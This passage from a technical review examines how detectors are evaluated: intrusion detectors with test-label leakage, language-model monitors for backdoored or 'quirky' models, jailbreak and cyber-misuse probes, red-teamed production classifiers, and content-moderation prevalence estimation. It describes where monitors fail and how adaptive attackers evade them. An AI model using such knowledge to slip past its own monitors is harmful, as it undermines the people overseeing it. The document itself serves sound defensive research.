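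Outside the main comparison, the order of detectors sometimes depended on how the checkpoint was chosen. On a version of CADETS whose training data all came before its test data, Orthrus led NodLink by 0.72 to 0.65 when checkpoints were selected on the test data, but trailed it by 0.32 to 0.48 at the last checkpoint. This reversal could be noise, because scores for the five copies of NodLink ranged from 0 to 1.

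### Label access and input access in Orthrus

Orthrus uses the test labels to choose its checkpoint, and a separate step uses test scores without labels. In that step, the released code takes the 20 highest scores in the test data, divides them into two clusters and flags the nodes in the upper cluster. Moon and colleagues classify this step as adaptation to the test distribution, not as selection with test labels.

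A security team would not yet have the labels needed to choose a checkpoint, but it could run the clustering step on its own traffic at the end of each day. The clustering step assumes that an attack is present, because dividing 20 scores into two clusters always produces a higher-scoring one, so the detector would raise alarms even on a day without attacks. *PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) describes clustering that makes this assumption as a form of data snooping, which means tuning on information that would be unavailable in practice.

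Bilot and Pasquier's summary of Orthrus describes a safer version of this step. The detector first applies a threshold equal to the highest error on validation data, then clusters only the nodes above it. On a day without attacks, it would flag nothing if no benign node passed the threshold. ADP cannot measure the difference between the two versions because it depends only on the ranking of nodes. A fair test would need to include days without attacks.

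### Thresholds from validation data only

A threshold can be unstable even when it is tuned without test data. In the earlier example, a smaller validation set raised the median number of false positives from 2 to 464. That example used only one trained model, so it does not show how often the problem occurs.

*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* also uses the highest benign validation score as the threshold, in a comparison of four learned detectors on four DARPA datasets. The researchers did not use the test period to train the detectors, choose checkpoints or set the threshold. They chose most checkpoints by performance on labelled attacks in earlier validation data, and switched off Orthrus's clustering. They also added a simple allowlist detector, which flags any process whose executable name or path did not appear in the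 training data.

The table shows F1, averaged over five training runs for each learned detector. Theseus, the researchers' own model, combines a graph network with a transformer.

| Dataset | Allowlist | Velox | Orthrus | MAGIC | Theseus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
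| Theia | 0.273 | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.251 |

The allowlist had the highest F1 on every dataset. A detector with low F1 can still be useful, because F1 counts every process in an attack and an analyst may need only one to start an investigation. On Cadets, an average of 88% of the processes that Velox flagged were part of an attack, although it found very few of the attack's processes. MAGIC, by contrast, had an AUROC of 0.997 on Trace but detected nothing at its threshold.

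The results also support part of Alvarez and colleagues' case for best thresholds. On Theia, multiplying Theseus's threshold by 0.6 raised its average F1 from 0.251 to 0.623, well above the allowlist's 0.273, with a false-positive rate of 0.03%. Theseus therefore ranked inputs better than its F1 under the validation rule suggested. But the researchers found the multiplier by testing a range of thresholds against the test labels, so 0.623 does not estimate how well the original procedure would perform.

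### Which claims about architecture survive

An earlier audit, *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), questioned whether these detectors need complex models. It re-implemented eight detectors in one framework and listed nine shortcomings. In Bilot and Pasquier's summary, these include text features learned from test data, thresholds set by hand, poorly tuned competitors and large differences between identical runs. The audit also introduced Velox, a small neural network that predicts the type of event between two linked nodes from the text attached to them, such as file paths. Velox matched the best existing detectors on five of seven DARPA datasets.

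This audit did not remove every form of label access. Velox's released code chooses its checkpoint by test ADP, and PIDSMaker, the framework behind the audit, does the same for every detector it includes. According to Moon and colleagues, the framework also reports the best of five training runs. Bilot and Pasquier describe the ADP of both Orthrus and Velox on CADETS as near-perfect, but Moon and colleagues found averages of 0.280 for Orthrus and 0.179 for Velox at the last checkpoint. Selection with test labels probably explains part of the difference, but it is unclear how much, because the two comparisons also differ in other settings.

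Moon and colleagues also found a bug in how Velox prepares its inputs. Velox should receive only a node's own features, x. When a node was both a source of events and the destination of d events in the same set, the code added its source and destination features together and divided by d. The network then received (x + dx)/d = (1 + 1/d)x, which reveals how many events had reached the node.

The bug's effect depended on which features Velox used. When the only feature was each node's type (process, file or network connection), fixing the bug reduced average ADP from 0.220 to 0.001 on CADETS and from 0.647 to almost zero on THEIA. The detector had been relying on the accidental information about the graph. With text features, the fix lowered ADP by 0.376 on CADETS but made no clear difference on THEIA. With another way of encoding file paths and other names, the corrected Velox reached an ADP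 of 1.00 on CADETS.

A simple network can therefore compete with a graph network, and on THEIA the corrected Velox beats Orthrus. However, Velox's original results do not show that a node's own attributes are enough for detection, because the network also received information about the graph. If an allowlist of familiar names does as well as a learned model, the benchmark may mainly test whether a detector notices new names, and an attacker who uses programs already on the computer would evade the allowlist.

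Most of the evidence for more complex models comes from Theia, the only one of the four datasets where Theseus clearly beat the other learned detectors. The researchers relate this to the quality of the text in the logs, which they measure by multiplying the share of text fields that are filled in by the variety of their contents. Theia scores 6.72 on this measure, and the others score between 1.74 and 3.97. This comparison cannot establish that better text caused the advantage, because there are only four datasets and they also differ in their attacks and ordinary activity.

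The size of that advantage is less certain because the main results for Theseus use extra features about graph structure on three datasets but not on Theia, and each choice is the one that gives higher average precision on the test set. These choices could have been made without using test results, and the researchers kept another setting that lowered Theseus's test scores on Theia. With the extra features, Theseus's average precision on Theia falls from 0.551 to 0.312, still well above MAGIC's 0.088, the best of the others. Its lead over Velox on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well flags match labels, nearly disappears, at 0.112 against 0.102. The evidence that Theseus ranks processes better on Theia is therefore stronger than the evidence that it flags them better.

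### Detectors on new computers

Even a clean benchmark score may not carry over to other computers. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five provenance-based detectors on data from users of a technology company's security services, using the detectors' released settings. When they trained and tested the detectors on the same isolated Windows machine, AUROC averaged 0.87. When they trained on a real user's Windows computer instead and kept the test the same, the average fell to 0.60.

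Xiao and colleagues also report a 38-point drop between operating systems, but only for detectors trained on Linux and tested on Windows. These had an average AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.87 for detectors trained and tested on Windows. Changing platform in the other direction improved the average, from 0.51 for detectors trained and tested on Linux to 0.64 for those trained on Windows and tested on Linux. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned more from the Windows data because it was more varied.

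AUROC averaged 0.61 on a real attack that mined cryptocurrency and 0.57 on one that stole information. Where benign activity changed often, three of the five detectors had false-positive rates above 23% even without an attack. These results reflect distribution shift as well as any weakness of the detectors, and benchmark results tuned without test labels would not have predicted them.

### How common the practice is

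Four of the nine implementations use test labels, but this share is not an estimate for the field. Even if the nine were a random sample from a large number of detectors, the 95% confidence interval for the share that use test labels would run from 14% to 79%. The sample was not random, because an audit of this kind can include only detectors with released code. The four cases are also not fully independent, because Orthrus and Velox come from overlapping groups of researchers. Moon and colleagues say that their findings do not measure how widespread the practice is.

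Reading code can also miss the use of test labels. A researcher may check the test results, change a setting by hand and rerun the detector without leaving any trace in the released code. NodLink's threshold comes from benign training scores, so it counts among the implementations that do not select with test labels. But according to Moon and colleagues, its developers chose five other settings by their results on DARPA data.

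## Language-model monitors tested with and without deployment data

Developers of language-model monitors can often get unlabelled deployment data, such as recent user conversations. They can fit the monitor to this data or use it only to set the threshold. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare monitors developed with and without such data.

### Online and offline detection in "quirky" models

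*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested monitors that flag unusual activity inside a model. In the online setting, the monitor was fitted only to trusted examples, which is an inductive protocol. In the offline setting, it also received the unlabelled test batch, which gave it input access.

Two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, were first trained to misbehave in a known way. They learned to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names in the "Alice" group, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names in the "Bob" group. The questions covered arithmetic, populations, sentiment and other topics. The monitor had to flag Bob prompts without having seen a labelled one.

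The trusted examples were Alice prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions, with four names from the Alice group. The test batch mixed Alice and Bob prompts from the hardest quarter, with twelve other names from each group. An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob, so a monitor could succeed by recognising the name. With more names, detection was equally hard or harder on all but one dataset.

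The best offline score, called quantum entropy, works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the trusted examples' activations.
2. Rescale the test activations so that trusted data would have a variance of 1 in every direction.
3. Find the directions in which the rescaled test batch varies by more than 1.
4. Score each test item by a compromise between its overall distance from the trusted mean (the Mahalanobis distance) and its distance along the direction with the most excess variance.

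A second offline score fits one Gaussian distribution to the trusted data and another to the test batch, then compares how likely each item is under the two. A third starts with the same two Gaussians, estimates which one each test item belongs to, and refits them, repeating both steps until the Gaussians stop changing.

The table shows AUROC averaged over the datasets. The attribution features estimate how much each part of the model affects its answer. The probe features estimate how far changes inside the model could mislead a simple classifier that predicts the answer.

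| Features and score | Sees the batch | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy | Yes | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, likelihood ratio | Yes | 0.828 | – |
| Activations, refitted Gaussians | Yes | 0.778 | – |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | No | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.827 | 0.639 |
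| Attribution, local outlier factor | No | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe, Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe, local outlier factor | No | 0.852 | 0.737 |

The other online methods scored between 0.51 and 0.74. Johnston and colleagues describe the offline advantage as modest. The closest comparison is between the Mahalanobis distance and quantum entropy, which extends it. The gap between the two protocols in this comparison is 12 points for Mistral and 5 for Llama. But the refitted Gaussians also had access to the batch and did worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance.

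### Why clustered anomalies help

The batch can help reveal the direction in which anomalies differ from trusted inputs. Suppose the rescaled activations have 100 dimensions and every anomaly lies 4 standard deviations from the trusted mean, all in the same direction. The Mahalanobis distance combines this displacement with ordinary variation in the other 99 dimensions, so its AUROC is only 0.77. Distance along the one relevant direction would have an AUROC above 0.99, but an online monitor cannot identify that direction.

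An offline monitor can find the direction in which the anomalies differ if the batch contains enough of them. When anomalies make up a share ε of the batch, the variance in that direction is 1 + 16ε(1 − ε), which is 2.4 if 10% of the items are anomalous and 1.16 if 1% are. In a batch of 1,000 items, chance alone produces some direction with a variance of about 1.7, so the monitor could find the larger cluster but not the smaller one. If the anomalies were instead spread evenly over all 100 directions, even a 10% share would raise each variance by less than 0.02, and the batch would not help the monitor find them.

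This matters for the quirky models because the Bob prompts were not rare. Quantum entropy comes from earlier work that assumed anomalies were rare and no trusted data was available. Johnston and colleagues note that their experiment reverses both assumptions. The offline advantage could disappear in a chatbot's traffic, where perhaps one conversation in a thousand is harmful.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, also compared the two settings, mostly on image classifiers. Their method makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how each item's loss changes. If the model processes two items in the same way, their losses should change together. The online score measures how strongly a test item's loss changes correlate with those of trusted items. The offline version also correlates the test items with one another,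 places all the items on a map, and scores each test item by its distance to the nearest trusted items.

The main test used backdoored classifiers, which give an attacker's chosen answer when an image contains a hidden trigger. The first two rows of the table below show a score that combines the reduction in successful attacks with the loss of accuracy on clean images. The score is 0.5 for a defence that does nothing and 1 for a perfect one. The other rows show AUROC for detecting images from unfamiliar datasets.

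| Test | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, 5% of training data poisoned | 0.928 | 0.972 |
| Backdoors, 0.1% of training data poisoned | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Images similar to CIFAR-10 | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| Images unlike CIFAR-10 | 0.904 | 0.939 |
| Images similar to CIFAR-100 | 0.797 | 0.769 |
| Images unlike CIFAR-100 | 0.811 | 0.862 |

Access to the batch lowered the score for unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones, probably because the unfamiliar images did not form a separate cluster. Keenan and colleagues attribute the offline gains partly to clustering, since items that trigger the same backdoor produce similar responses. Clustering was also helped by their test batches, which for CIFAR-10 contained 5,000 clean images and 4,500 with triggers. The backdoor scores in both columns are best cases because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest score on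 the test labels.

On backdoored language models, the online method already had an AUROC of 0.98 or more, so the batch could have added little. The offline method separated Alice from Bob perfectly on a quirky addition task, but that task was easier than the one above because it used only the two original names and its trusted and test questions were equally difficult.

Neither study scored a fitted offline detector on a fresh batch. The results are therefore differences between protocols, and they don't show how much of the gain a frozen detector would keep. This is a particular problem for Johnston and colleagues, who compare the offline setting to collecting anomalies as they arise and using them to improve a detector for the future, but measured it on the anomalies already collected.

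### Thresholds from curated prompts

A team can also use real traffic only to set the monitor's threshold, without changing its scores. Tehabsim and colleagues compared thresholds set on curated prompts with thresholds set on real ones for five detectors. Four use a model's internals, and the fifth flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. They tested each detector on four language models and twelve families of jailbreaks.

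The curated prompts came from Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training chatbots. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 Dolly prompts, then applied it to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. The table shows the false-positive rates on the ToxicChat prompts.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
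| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Improbable text | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Sampling error explains little of this. By the threshold arithmetic given earlier, a threshold set on 200 prompts should flag about 5.5% of another 500 similar prompts, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. The rates for MTK, the main detector in the study, are 3 to 11 standard deviations above that. Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance would rarely produce a rate above about 9%, and 16 of the 20 rates exceed that. When they calibrated MTK on a ToxicChat sample as small as the Dolly one, its false-positive rate was still lower than with the Dolly threshold.

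One cause was that Dolly supplied 300 of the 800 benign examples that MTK and the linear probe use for reference. Both methods therefore scored other Dolly prompts as especially normal, and the threshold came out too low. This can't be the whole explanation, because the detector of improbable text uses no reference examples and also exceeded its budget on every model. Curated instructions probably differ from what users type in many ways. The Dolly thresholds exceeded the budget in 19 of 20 cases on WildChat's real conversations. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not exactly.

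The researchers then kept the same detector but set new thresholds on about 1,000 benign ToxicChat prompts, separate from the 500 used for testing. MTK's false-positive rate fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, which is within the range expected from sampling error. But its average detection rate over the twelve families also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The higher detection rates had depended on flagging 24% and 12% of real benign prompts, which the Dolly test had not shown.

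Most of the other detectors also caught fewer attacks. GradSafe, for example, fell from 75% to 35% on Mistral. HiddenDetect rose from 4% to 9% on Mistral because its Dolly threshold had been too strict for real users. With a stricter budget of 1%, no detector that reads internal activity caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although one had an average AUROC of 0.962.

This recalibration needed real prompts already labelled benign. If harm is rare, a team could get nearly the same result from unlabelled recent traffic. For example, if 0.1% of conversations are harmful and the team flags the highest-scoring 1%, the false-positive rate must be between 0.9% and 1.0%, however good the detector is. This shortcut is the fixed alert budget discussed earlier, so it works only while harm is rare.

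### Changing the reference examples

Tehabsim and colleagues found that the change to MTK's reference bank described in the first section had different side effects on other models. On Vicuna, detection of the target attack family rose from 1% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 56% to 49%. On Mistral, average detection of the other families fell from 47% to 10%.

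To check how much of this was due to the particular examples, the researchers inserted ordinary harmful prompts instead. Detection of the other families then fell only to 42% on Mistral and stayed at 56% on Vicuna. On Llama-2, adding examples of the new attack raised detection of the target family from 4% to 71% and lowered detection of the other families from 61% to 56%. Ordinary prompts caused the same fall on Llama-2, so the attack examples did not reduce detection of the other families any further.

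When the reference bank was randomly redrawn, with the test prompts and the rest of the detector fixed, detection of the same family on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. On Llama-2, MTK's AUROC for the family depended on three formatting errors in the pool of malicious examples. Across 50 draws, AUROC tended to be higher when the bank contained more of these errors (rank correlation 0.83).

These results make the released version of MTK harder to interpret. It uses a fixed random seed for each language model, which determines the reference bank and the sample of attack prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues compared it with runs using other seeds. By average AUROC, the released seed ranked second of 50 on Llama-2 and first on the other three models. Randomly picked seeds would do this well about once in three million tries. The researchers draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen, but choosing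 them by test results would produce this pattern. Average AUROC differed little between seeds, so any inflation from such a choice would be small. On Mistral, however, the released seed detected 100% of the one family, compared with a median of 30% across the 50 runs.

### A guarantee that assumes similar traffic

Conversations also differ in length, which affects monitors that check the text repeatedly as the model writes it. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 50 steps, it would interrupt 39% of safe conversations.

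*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by calibrating on whole conversations. A separate model scores the safety of the text so far at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this score falls below a threshold. A safe conversation counts as a false alarm if its score falls below the threshold at any step. If k of n safe calibration conversations are false alarms, (k + 1)/(n + 1) must not exceed the target rate. This is the same expression that gave the expected false-positive rate for the next benign item. A stricter version makes the target hold for a chosen share of possible calibration samples, such as 90%.

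Both versions stayed within their targets on mathematics problems and on two public collections of harmful conversations. These tests used no live traffic, and the guarantee assumes that the calibration conversations are exchangeable with those the monitor will judge. In the Dolly experiment, where this assumption failed, the threshold missed its target badly. A shift towards longer conversations could also raise the false-alarm rate, because each would give the monitor more chances to cross the threshold.

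The monitor detected nearly all harmful outputs in one of the two collections but less than 80% in the other. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the difference to the scoring models. The scoring model for the first collection had been trained on that collection's training set, while the one for the second was a general-purpose safety classifier. The higher detection rate may therefore partly reflect training on data from the same source as the test data.

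### A cyber-misuse probe trained on deployment data

Reflection AI's *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* gives more direct evidence about the value of deployment data. Its monitor is a small classifier that reads the activations of the company's model Beam at every token. The researchers trained it on 52,387 conversations, about half of them from deployment. The rest came from two outside vendors and from a synthetic campaign in which one AI system tried to get another to help with cyberattacks.

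The validation and test sets contained the same sources in similar proportions. Related conversations stayed in the same set, but the paper does not describe a split by date. The main result therefore describes a monitor with access to data from the same sources as the test set, and does not measure its performance on later traffic.

The researchers set the thresholds to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations. The monitor flagged 5.4% of benign test conversations overall, but the rate varied widely between sources. The last two rows of the table come from outside datasets not used for training or calibration.

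| Test data | Harmful items detected | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Vendor: Gray Swan | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Vendor: Handshake | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| CyberSecEval, single requests | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| SWE-chat, real coding sessions | – | 0.6% |

The Gray Swan false-positive rate is imprecise, with a standard error of almost 9 points. Even excluding Gray Swan, the same thresholds flagged between 0.6% and 9.6% of benign items. Unlike the Dolly thresholds, these were too cautious for ordinary coding work, because the benign validation conversations were deliberately difficult. A stricter setting, which allowed the monitor to flag 1% of benign validation conversations, widened the difference in detection between sources. The monitor caught 92% of harmful conversations from the synthetic campaign but 73% of those from deployment.

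In another experiment, the researchers trained three types of monitor either on the synthetic campaign alone or on a similar amount of data from all the sources. The table shows AUROC restricted to false-positive rates up to 10% and rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each test item is a chunk, meaning a single request, action or explanation within a conversation.

| Monitor | Campaign test, campaign only | Campaign test, all sources | Deployment and vendor test, campaign only | Deployment and vendor test, all sources |
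|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main monitor | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.698 | 0.836 |
| Token-by-token network | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.647 | 0.774 |
| Attention-based monitor | 0.854 | 0.814 | 0.625 | 0.713 |

For the main monitor, training on all the sources raised the score on deployment and vendor conversations by 13.8 points and lowered it on synthetic campaign conversations by less than 1 point. The gain is a protocol gap that comes from training on the same sources used for testing, and it is useful if future traffic resembles the deployment data. A team with only the synthetic campaign would have measured 0.937 on held-out synthetic conversations and then 0.698 on the deployment and vendor data. Varying the conditions within the campaign would not have revealed this drop, because switching between simulated and real software tools, or between direct and adversarial requests, changed the score by at most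 about 0.01.

The labels add some uncertainty to all these figures. A language model assigned the labels by working through a series of policy questions, and the same procedure was used for the training, validation and test data. The monitor could therefore learn the labeller's mistakes and score higher by repeating them in the test. Labelling mistakes may also have lowered its score. When the researchers read benign-labelled chunks that the monitor had flagged in harmful conversations, many appeared to be harmful.

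### Production classifiers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's classifiers block conversations in which a user appears to be getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company trained the first version on synthetic conversations generated from written rules, together with large pools of benign inputs and outputs. That version refused 0.38% of production traffic.

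*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a rate of 0.05% for the next version. Anthropic measured it in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without blocking anything. The two rates come from different periods, so changes in the traffic may explain part of the drop.

Measuring the flag rate on live traffic requires no labels, and when harm is rare, the flag rate is a good estimate of the false-positive rate. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful and the classifiers flag 500. If they catch all 100, the false-positive rate is 0.04%, and if they catch none, it is 0.05%. Because the flag rate is the same in both cases, it doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the classifiers catch.

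Evidence about detection has to come from elsewhere, and Anthropic got it by paying people to attack the system. In one design tested before the final one, a classifier that needed little compute checked every exchange and sent about 10% of traffic to a better classifier. The researchers set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal testing. They set the second classifier's threshold on WildChat, using the 0.1% target mentioned in the first section. Tehabsim and colleagues' results support using real conversations for the second threshold. The first threshold depends on past attacks, but the paid attackers could look for ways around it, which makes the test harder than scoring a held-out sample of old attacks.

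These attackers found 5 serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for Anthropic's implementation of the earlier design. With counts this small, a difference at least this large in the new design's favour would occur by chance about 11% of the time if the true rates were equal. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

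In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) developed probes that use Gemini's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini products. They tested on nine kinds of data, including random long-context traffic, multi-turn conversations and existing jailbreaks. To avoid tuning to the test distribution, they deliberately included only two of the nine kinds in the validation data used to set the thresholds, and left four out of both the training and validation data.

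This design is stricter than Reflection AI's main test, in which every source appeared in all three sets. It showed that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. Kramár and colleagues responded with a new type of probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average over all tokens, so that a short harmful passage counts even in a long document. The long-context data were only in the test set. If the researchers noticed the problem there, the test data influenced the probe's design, and the score on long prompts may be slightly too high even though no threshold or weight was fitted to those prompts.

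Google's best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as classifiers, at a small fraction of the cost. Sending the uncertain 8% of cases to Flash reduced the error further, though the error bars were wide. None of the techniques greatly reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. The prompts meant to measure false alarms were a mixture of capability tests, synthetic prompts and user traffic with personal information removed. The false-positive rate on this mixture does not directly predict the rate on live traffic. Google could measure the live rate as Anthropic did, by running the probes without acting on their flags.

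## How platforms tune and measure monitors on live traffic

Social media platforms continually retune their monitors on live traffic. A classifier scores each new post, and the platform removes posts above a threshold or sends them to reviewers. The reviewers' decisions then become training data for the next version of the classifier. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison of Meta write that automated systems now decide almost every eligible case unless the law requires human review. Human effort has moved from making these decisions to checking samples of them.

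A platform can set the threshold by review capacity (the fixed alert budget discussed earlier) or by a target precision. For a 90% target, it finds the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of last month's flags were right. That precision may not last, because it falls when violations become rarer. If violations become half as common and the classifier's error rates stay the same, precision drops from 90% to 82%.

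### Why reviewing flagged posts is not enough

Reviews of flagged posts show the classifier's precision at the current threshold and at any higher one. They don't cover posts below the threshold, so they cannot show how much harm the classifier misses or what would happen if the platform lowered the threshold.

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts a month and can review 1,000 flagged posts. In March, it retrains its classifier on the reviewed posts. Reviewers also label a random sample of 2,000 unflagged posts each month.

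| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged and reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Violations among them | 800 | 950 |
| Precision | 80% | 95% |
| Violations in the sample of unflagged posts | 4 | 40 |
| Estimated violations among all 99,000 unflagged posts | 198 | 1,980 |
| Estimated detection rate | 80% | 32% |

The random sample shows that the classifier now misses most violations, perhaps because a new spam campaign uses wording it has never seen. Sampling error cannot explain the drop in the detection rate, because the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. They run from 61% to 94% in March and from 26% to 40% in April. The flagged posts alone suggest that retraining worked, since precision rose from 80% to 95%.

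Retraining on April's flagged posts would not help much, because they include few examples of the new campaign. The 40 violations in the random sample would be more useful.

### Measuring the harm that users see

When violations are rare, a random sample contains very few of them, so Pinterest uses its classifiers' scores to find more. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and defines prevalence as the share of views on a given day that went to violating content. Posts removed before anyone sees them do not count, so prevalence measures the harm that got past enforcement.

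Each day, Pinterest draws a random sample in which a post's chance of selection depends on its view count and risk score. A language model labels the sampled posts. Pinterest then weights each post in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so that high-scoring posts don't count too much.

For example, suppose 1,000 of a day's 100,000 posts have high scores and all posts have the same number of views. The platform labels 500 high-scoring posts and 500 others, and finds 200 violations in the first group and two in the second. Violations make up 20% of the sample, but the estimate for all posts is 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 0.4%, or about 0.8%. About half of that estimate comes from two low-scoring posts, so it is imprecise. Dobi and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation. Relying moderately on the scores to choose the sample made the estimates more precise, but relying on them too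 heavily made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with moderate reliance.

In production, using the scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's prevalence. Because the estimates do not depend on the scores being accurate, a platform can use a monitor's scores to help measure the violations that monitor misses. When the researchers made the simulated scores less informative, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence, though the confidence interval widened by up to 63%.

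Researchers outside a platform can use simple random samples. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) uses one day of tweets to estimate how common hate speech was in each language. Many of the tweets were in English, which had a relatively low rate of hate speech, so the overall rate understated how much users of some other languages saw.

### Correcting for labelling errors

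Even a small rate of labelling errors can distort the estimate when violations are rare. If the labeller catches a share r of violations and wrongly labels a share f of benign views as violating, a true prevalence θ produces a measured prevalence of

m = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Dobi and colleagues consider a true prevalence of 0.1%, with r = 90% and f = 0.1%. The measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

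θ = (m − f)/(r − f).

Here it gives (0.19% − 0.1%)/(90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%. In an earlier section, the same calculation gave Monday's share of harmful conversations, using a classifier's detection and false-positive rates.

The correction assumes that r and f have not changed since the platform measured them. Suppose f rises to 0.15% the next month because users start discussing a sensitive news story, while the true prevalence stays at 0.1%. The measured prevalence becomes 0.24%. Correcting it with the old f gives 0.16%, so the platform would report a false 56% increase in harm.

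Measuring f accurately also takes many labels. With 10,000 benign validation items, the platform would expect about ten false positives. The sampling error in f alone would give the corrected prevalence a standard error of about 0.035 percentage points, a third of the true prevalence.

Pinterest re-estimates r and f by having people check random subsamples of its daily samples. It applies the correction only when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence or when the labeller's bias becomes large enough to be mistaken for a real trend. Staff also use the mistakes they find to improve the labelling prompt. Testing the new prompt on those same mistakes would make it look too accurate, so Pinterest needs later samples to measure the new prompt's error rates. The paper gives neither absolute prevalence levels nor the labeller's error rates for individual policies, so outsiders cannot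 check how much the correction would matter.

### What has to stay constant between periods

If a platform labels posts only once and then relies on scores, it has to assume that some relationship between scores and labels stays the same. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compares two such assumptions. The first is that the distribution of scores stays the same among violating posts and among benign posts. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses a simple form of this assumption. The second is that the classifier's calibration curve stays the same, so posts with a given score are as likely to be violating as before.

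The two assumptions can give very different answers. Suppose 10% of last month's posts were violations. The classifier flagged 80% of the violations and 10% of the benign posts, which is 17% of all posts. This month it flags 31%. Under the first assumption, the share of violations is now (31% − 10%)/(80% − 10%), or 30%.

Under the second assumption, 47% of flagged posts and 2.4% of unflagged posts are still violations, so violations make up only 16% of all posts. We can't tell which answer is right from the number of flags alone.

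Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with a strong classifier, which separates the two classes well, and a weak one. In the labelled data, the true share of violations was between 20% and 31%. The table shows their estimates for the later data.

| What actually stayed constant | Classifier | True share | Estimate from constant score distributions | Estimate from constant calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
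| Score distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave accurate estimates when the assumption was right. A wrong assumption caused errors of a few points in the strong classifier's estimates and 36 to 65 points in the weak classifier's.

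They also estimated how common toxic comments on news stories were on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube during 2022. Crowd workers labelled about 1,150 comments posted on each platform in August 2021, and Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored the later comments. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter had fewer toxic comments than Reddit under the first assumption and more under the second. The choice of assumption affected the estimates much more than sampling error did.

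In May 2022, the Perspective API changed and began giving many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick fitted a new calibration curve for the changed classifier, using the same labelled comments. Toxicity estimates that assumed constant score distributions still fell sharply at that point, while those that assumed a constant calibration curve barely changed. A sudden, lasting drop in toxicity on all three platforms was unlikely, so the result supports assuming a constant calibration curve for these data. The evidence is indirect because Wu and Resnick had no labels from 2022.

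A campaign designed to avoid the classifier would break both assumptions. Its violating posts would score lower than earlier violations, and low-scoring posts would become more likely to be violations. Wu and Resnick suggest labelling a second sample from a later period to see which relationship held. Pinterest's daily labelling largely avoids the problem, although its labeller's error rates can still change.

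### Error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act

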